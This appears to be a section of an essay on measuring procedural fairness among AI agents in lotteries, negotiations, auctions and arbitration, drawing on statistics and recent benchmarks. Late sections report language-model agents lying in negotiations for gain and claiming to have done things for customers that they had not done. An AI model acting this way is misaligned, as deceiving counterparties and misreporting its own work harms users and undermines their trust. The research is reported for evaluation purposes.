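Suppose ten agents with equal claims draw lots for a machine on 1,000 nights. The evaluator first checks that the operator followed the rules. If the agents committed to secret numbers and then revealed them, anyone can recompute each winner from the records. The evaluator also needs a list of every draw the operator started, because an operator could discard results it dislikes and still have valid records for the draws it kept. Checking the background conditions takes more investigation, such as finding out whether one principal entered two agents or whether somebody misled an agent into staying out.

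Unequal results aren't unfair in themselves in this lottery. One agent gets everything each night and nine get nothing, so an inequality index calculated from a single night would be at its maximum whether the draw was fair or rigged. Condemning the lottery on that basis is the typical mistake of judging a pure procedure by its outcomes.

Over many draws, however, the results can be evidence of a broken procedure. Each agent should win about 100 of the 1,000 draws, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. An agent that wins 130 is 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number. In a fair lottery, a particular agent has about a 0.13 per cent chance of winning at least 130 draws.

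But if the evaluator picked out the luckiest of the ten agents after seeing the results, the relevant figure is the chance that any of them would win 130 times. That is about ten times as high, or 1.3 per cent, so about one in every 100 fair lotteries of this size would produce such a result. Such a result is a good reason to inspect the random number generator and the list of entries, but it doesn't prove that anyone rigged the lottery. The evaluator can skip this correction only if they already had a reason to suspect that agent, for example because the operator owns it.

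Counting wins can also miss faults. If a fault raises one agent's chance from 10 to 11 per cent, that agent will win about 110 of the 1,000 draws, which is about one standard deviation above the expected 100. The same bias would need about 10,000 draws to stand out as clearly as the 130 wins do. An operator could also give every agent exactly 100 nights but reserve the nights before important deadlines for a friend.

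### Swapping roles

A more direct test is to swap the agents' positions and see whether their prospects change. Bansal and colleagues did this in their simulated market by listing three otherwise identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the three positions about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the restaurant in third place 57.1 per cent of the time and the contractor in third place 66.7 per cent of the time.

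When the agents differ, swapping roles separates the effect of skill from that of position. Suppose the laboratory's agent and the newspaper's agent repeatedly bargain over 100 credits, and their positions differ only in who makes the first offer. The laboratory's agent gets 62 credits on average when it goes first and 54 when it goes second. Its overall average is 58, so its skill adds 8 credits to an even split, and going first adds another 4. An evaluator who saw only the negotiations in which it went first would wrongly attribute all 12 extra credits to skill.

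*PieArena* applied this method on a large scale. Every model faced every other model in both roles and spoke first equally often, and a statistical model separated the effect of skill from the effects of role and speaking order. In one scenario, a homeowner haggled with a contractor over a price. The statistical model estimated that, between equally skilled agents, the one in the stronger role would get about 58 per cent of the gains when it spoke first and 65 per cent when it spoke second.

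Whether such an effect is a fault depends on where the role comes from. A homeowner can't switch roles with a contractor, so any advantage of either role is part of the situation the two sides bring to the negotiation. But the designer of the procedure chooses the order of speaking, and should alternate it or toss a coin if the order affects the outcome.

### Perfect procedures

A claim of perfect procedural justice rests on a proof. The evaluator should check the proof, list its assumptions and compare each one with the agents and software in use. For a second-price auction, this includes asking the principals what the item is worth to them and checking that their agents assign it the same value.

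Ordinary testing can refute the guarantee by finding one counterexample, but it can't establish it. Suppose a program divides computing time correctly in 1,000 test runs. At the 95 per cent confidence level, this rules out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. A marketplace that ran the program a million times a day could still get about 3,000 wrong divisions daily. The failure rate in use may be even higher, because testers tend to try typical cases while an agent seeking an advantage looks for unusual ones.

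The exception is a test that covers every possible case. If three agents can each bid any whole number of credits from 1 to 12, there are 1,728 combinations of true values, and in each combination, each agent has 11 possible false bids. A computer can quickly check all 57,024 lies, assuming the other agents bid truthfully. If no lie benefits the agent who tells it, the auction is strategy-proof for those bids, because the other agents' true values cover every combination of bids they could make.

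A failure doesn't show which part of the guarantee was wrong. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes testing strategy-proofness by giving three agents different values, such as 40, 65 and 90, and checking whether the winner bids 90. If the others bid truthfully and the agent with the highest value bids 80, it still wins. The auction's rules may still be strategy-proof, but the evaluator has learned that this agent doesn't always bid its value. If it bids 60, the item goes to the agent with a value of 65 instead. The guarantee then fails for this auction with these agents, although the theorem about truthful bidding remains correct.

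It also matters whether a theorem guarantees an outcome or only shows that it is possible. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which self-interested choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. It adds one of four mechanisms to help agents cooperate: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing a new partner's past behaviour, delegating their choice to a mediator, or signing contracts with payments that depend on what each agent does. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, each mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone gets the payoff from full cooperation. In its experiments, six language models came close to that payoff under some mechanisms but not others.

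| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with detailed histories | 23% |
| Repeated play | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

The theorem shows the good outcome is possible, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria, including one in which nobody cooperates. None of the mechanisms is therefore a perfect procedure for this group of agents. The results also depend on which agents take part. In simulated populations where users kept switching to better-performing models, repeated play, mediators and contracts all achieved at least 99 per cent of the possible gain.

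### Imperfect procedures

An average can hide which agents lose from a procedure's errors. Under contracts, a version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114 per cent of what it would have gained from full cooperation, while GPT-4o got 45 per cent.

Suppose an AI arbiter decides 1,000 refund claims and gets 8 per cent of them wrong. Agents running on strong models brought 500 of the claims, and agents running on weak models brought the rest. Half of each group's claims were justified.

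| Agent that brought the claim | Wrong decisions | Justified claims rejected | Unjustified claims upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 20 of 500 (4%) | 5 of 250 (2%) | 15 of 250 (6%) |
| Weak model | 60 of 500 (12%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |

The difference between 4 and 12 per cent is about 4.7 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 claims in each group, the same percentages would mean 2 errors in one group and 6 in the other, which chance could easily explain.

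The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Users of strong models won 10 more claims than they should have, and users of weak models won 40 fewer. An arbiter that was wrong 8 per cent of the time for both groups, but always in favour of one and against the other, would have equal error rates and still be badly biased.

The arbiter's rules are meant to find out which claims are justified, and they fail to do so three times as often for users of weak models. If the operator replied that the arbiter heard both sides and followed the rules in every case, it would be making the second typical mistake, which is to excuse an imperfect procedure because everyone kept to its rules. The same reply would be a strong defence of a draw.

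There may be an innocent explanation, such as users of weak models bringing harder cases. The evaluator can test this with another swap, by having both models write a claim from the facts of each dispute and submitting both claims to the arbiter. If the decision depends on which model wrote the claim, the arbiter is responding to the presentation and not just the facts.

An appeal process can reduce the harm from errors but distribute the remaining errors more unequally. Suppose appeals reverse 80 per cent of the wrong rejections they challenge. Strong agents appeal against all 5 of theirs, while weak agents appeal against only 25 of their 50. The appeals correct 24 of the 55 errors, leaving 1 for users of strong models and 30 for users of weak ones. The ratio of weak-model to strong-model errors therefore rises from 10 to 1 to 30 to 1.

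An evaluator should compare an imperfect procedure with the best feasible alternative rather than with perfection. If another arbiter were wrong in 9 per cent of each group's claims, it would make 90 errors instead of 80, but only 45 of them would affect users of weak models, down from 60. An evaluator can measure this trade-off, but someone still has to decide how many extra errors are acceptable to distribute them more equally.

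All of these measurements require the evaluator to know the right answers. The evaluator can get them by building cases around facts that the participants can't see. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for price negotiations. Each of 13 language models bargained 1,800 times with a simulated buyer or seller whose secret limit the evaluators knew. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides.

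Because the simulated counterpart followed known rules, Zhang and colleagues could also calculate how well the best possible strategy would do against it. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 got 69 per cent of the total gains on average, which was 76 per cent of what the best strategy would have got. The second figure is a better measure of skill, because no agent could have expected to get all the gains.

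### Quasi-pure procedures

The evaluator of a quasi-pure procedure should first test whether results stay within its limits, because a result outside them is a violation even if the draw was fair. For example, suppose a rule guarantees three principals 2 hours each and allocates the other 6 of the night's 12 hours by lot. If someone gets less than 2 hours on even one night in 1,000, the procedure has failed this test.

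If there are no violations, the evaluator checks the 6,000 draws for individual hours. Each principal should win about 2,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 37. About four nights in 1,000 should give one principal 8 hours and the others 2 each, so such a night needs no explanation. If none occurred in 1,000 nights, that would be suspicious, because a fair lottery would produce that result less than 2 per cent of the time. The operator may have been quietly repeating draws that looked too uneven.

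### What current benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for negotiation and cooperation among language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 measured outcomes. Some of their metrics require an independent standard, while others measure only how well an agent did for its own side.

The share of the gains that one side captures measures its skill. A high score is not evidence that the deal was fair, since a score of 100 per cent means that the other side got nothing. Tewolde and colleagues similarly write that in games like theirs "there is no independent metric" for an individual agent's performance, which one can judge only relative to other agents. One can still judge the group by how much of the possible gain from cooperation it achieves.

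Whether agents made a deal when they should have is a separate question with a right answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all but the weakest model closed at least 95 per cent of the possible deals, and the models almost never agreed to a deal when no price suited both sides. Closing deals and getting good terms were separate abilities. For example, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent of possible deals and got 52 per cent of the gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also counts rounds and measures the gains before and after allowing for the cost of delay. Its benchmark is a pair of rational agents, who would settle within two rounds whenever a worthwhile deal exists.

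*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score that also depends on how evenly the two sides share the gains. Any deal gets 20 points, plus up to 80 more in proportion to the product of the two sides' gains, and the total shrinks slightly with each round of talks. Suppose the newspaper sells its 4 hours in the first round, and any price between 60 and 90 credits benefits both sides. A price of 75 scores 100, a price of 66 scores 71 and a price of 61 scores 30.

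This score treats an equal split as the right outcome, which is reasonable if the two principals have agreed to share the gains equally. If they haven't, and the sale is quasi-pure, all three prices may be equally fair, but the score still penalises the two that don't split the gains equally.

Some of the benchmark's other findings don't depend on that choice. The deals achieved only 57 to 67 per cent of the possible joint gains on average, depending on the model, so both sides could often have done better. At most 8.9 per cent of any model's deals both came close to the maximum joint gain and split the gains no more unevenly than about 72 to 28.

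Even when both sides want equality, splitting each good in half can waste value, as it did with the machine's time and memory. A task in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tests for this mistake. Two agents with opposite preferences divide two goods, and splitting each in half achieves only 75 per cent of the possible total value.

The same work proposes an envy-freeness check for three agents dividing five indivisible tasks, but the check may be impossible to pass. If every task takes an hour, one agent must do at least two while another does at most one, and the busier agent will envy the other. An evaluator should establish that an envy-free division exists before counting envy as a failure.

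Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, studied pairs of agents in which one followed an ethical framework and the other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over clinical need. Neither agent's own allocation was ethically adequate, but their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. They conclude that evaluations should assess the system, not the individual agent. They call this fairness procedural, but they test the final allocation against separate criteria, so in Rawls's terms they assume imperfect procedural justice. Pure procedural justice would make little sense when some patients need treatment more than others.

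Fewer metrics examine the procedure itself. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for rule violations in customer-service tasks that agents had apparently completed successfully. They checked, for example, whether an agent had followed company policy, described it correctly and done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the apparent successes involved a violation. These figures depend partly on the judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested.

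These were single agents serving customers, but the method would also suit negotiations and draws. What a violation means depends on the type. An agent that cancels an order without checking the customer's identity has done something wrong, but it may still have cancelled the right order. If an operator skips a step that makes a draw random, the winner can't still be the right one, because there is no separate standard for who should win.

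Researchers have also measured honesty, another background condition. In *PieArena*, language models judged that Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of about 40 per cent and Grok 4 at about 11 per cent. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. Ranking agents only by their share of the gains would therefore partly reward deception.

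| Source | Metric | Type it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *PieArena* | One side's share of the gains | None, since it measures skill |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether agents trade only when a deal is possible | Perfect or imperfect |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Deals, delay and gains compared with rational agents | Imperfect |
| Liu and colleagues | Large and evenly shared gains | Imperfect, with equal gains as the standard |
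| Tewolde and colleagues | The group's gain compared with full cooperation | Imperfect |
| Bansal and colleagues | Customers' welfare compared with the best possible choices | Imperfect |
| Chaki and colleagues | Whether the joint allocation meets ethical criteria | Imperfect |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Whether each side does at least as well as with no deal | Quasi-pure, as a test of the limits |
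| Bansal and colleagues | Choices when identical businesses change places | Pure |
| *PieArena* | Rate of lying | Pure or quasi-pure, as a background condition |
| Cao and colleagues | Successes without broken rules | Any type, but decisive only for pure and quasi-pure |

A benchmark can appear in several rows because it collects several kinds of evidence. Adding these into one score would be a mistake. If an agent's share of the gains were averaged with its honesty, an agent that lied could offset its lower honesty score by getting a good enough price.

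### Whether people think the procedure was fair

None of these metrics measures whether the participants felt fairly treated. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied that question with simulated legal disputes and found that people tended to consider a hearing fairer when the parties controlled the presentation of evidence, even if they lost. Tom Tyler's later research on courts and the police found that people also cared whether the authorities seemed neutral, treated them with respect and had good motives. Those who felt fairly treated were more willing to accept decisions that went against them.

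Perceived fairness is therefore worth measuring, but it can't replace the other tests. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some people give their views only after the experimenter had made the decision. Speaking afterwards made the procedure seem fairer than not speaking at all, though less fair than speaking beforehand. An operator could presumably raise its fairness ratings by inviting comments and not reading them.

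Evaluators can test whether agents' voice has any influence by changing what the agents say. They could submit 100 refund claims twice, once with the receipt that proves the claim and once without it. If the arbiter gives the same answer both times for 90 of the claims, it mostly ignored the agents' evidence, even if they had a chance to speak. Evaluators can also measure some aspects of treatment without asking anyone's opinion. Cao and colleagues warn that agents may demand more proof of identity from some groups of users than from others, and evaluators can count those demands in conversation logs.

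People may also fail to notice a real disadvantage, as participants in Project Deal apparently did when they rated the weaker model's deals just as fair as the stronger model's. Pleasant treatment could make this worse. Zhang and colleagues found that every model did worse against counterparts whose messages gave real clues to their attitude, and suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

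The evaluator should ask the principals, not their agents, because an agent's rating is only more text from a model. The same is true of the reputation scores in *PieArena*, which language models assigned after reading the negotiations. Human annotators helped validate those scores, but the scores measure a reader's impression of the negotiator, not the feelings of the person it bargained for.

It also helps to ask the principals for ratings twice, before and after they learn the result. If winners and losers give similar ratings beforehand but very different ones afterwards, the later ratings mostly reflect who won. The principals must also have seen enough to form an opinion. A principal who is told only that her agent bought 4 hours for 75 credits can say whether she likes the price, but she would have to read the negotiation to judge how the other side treated her agent.
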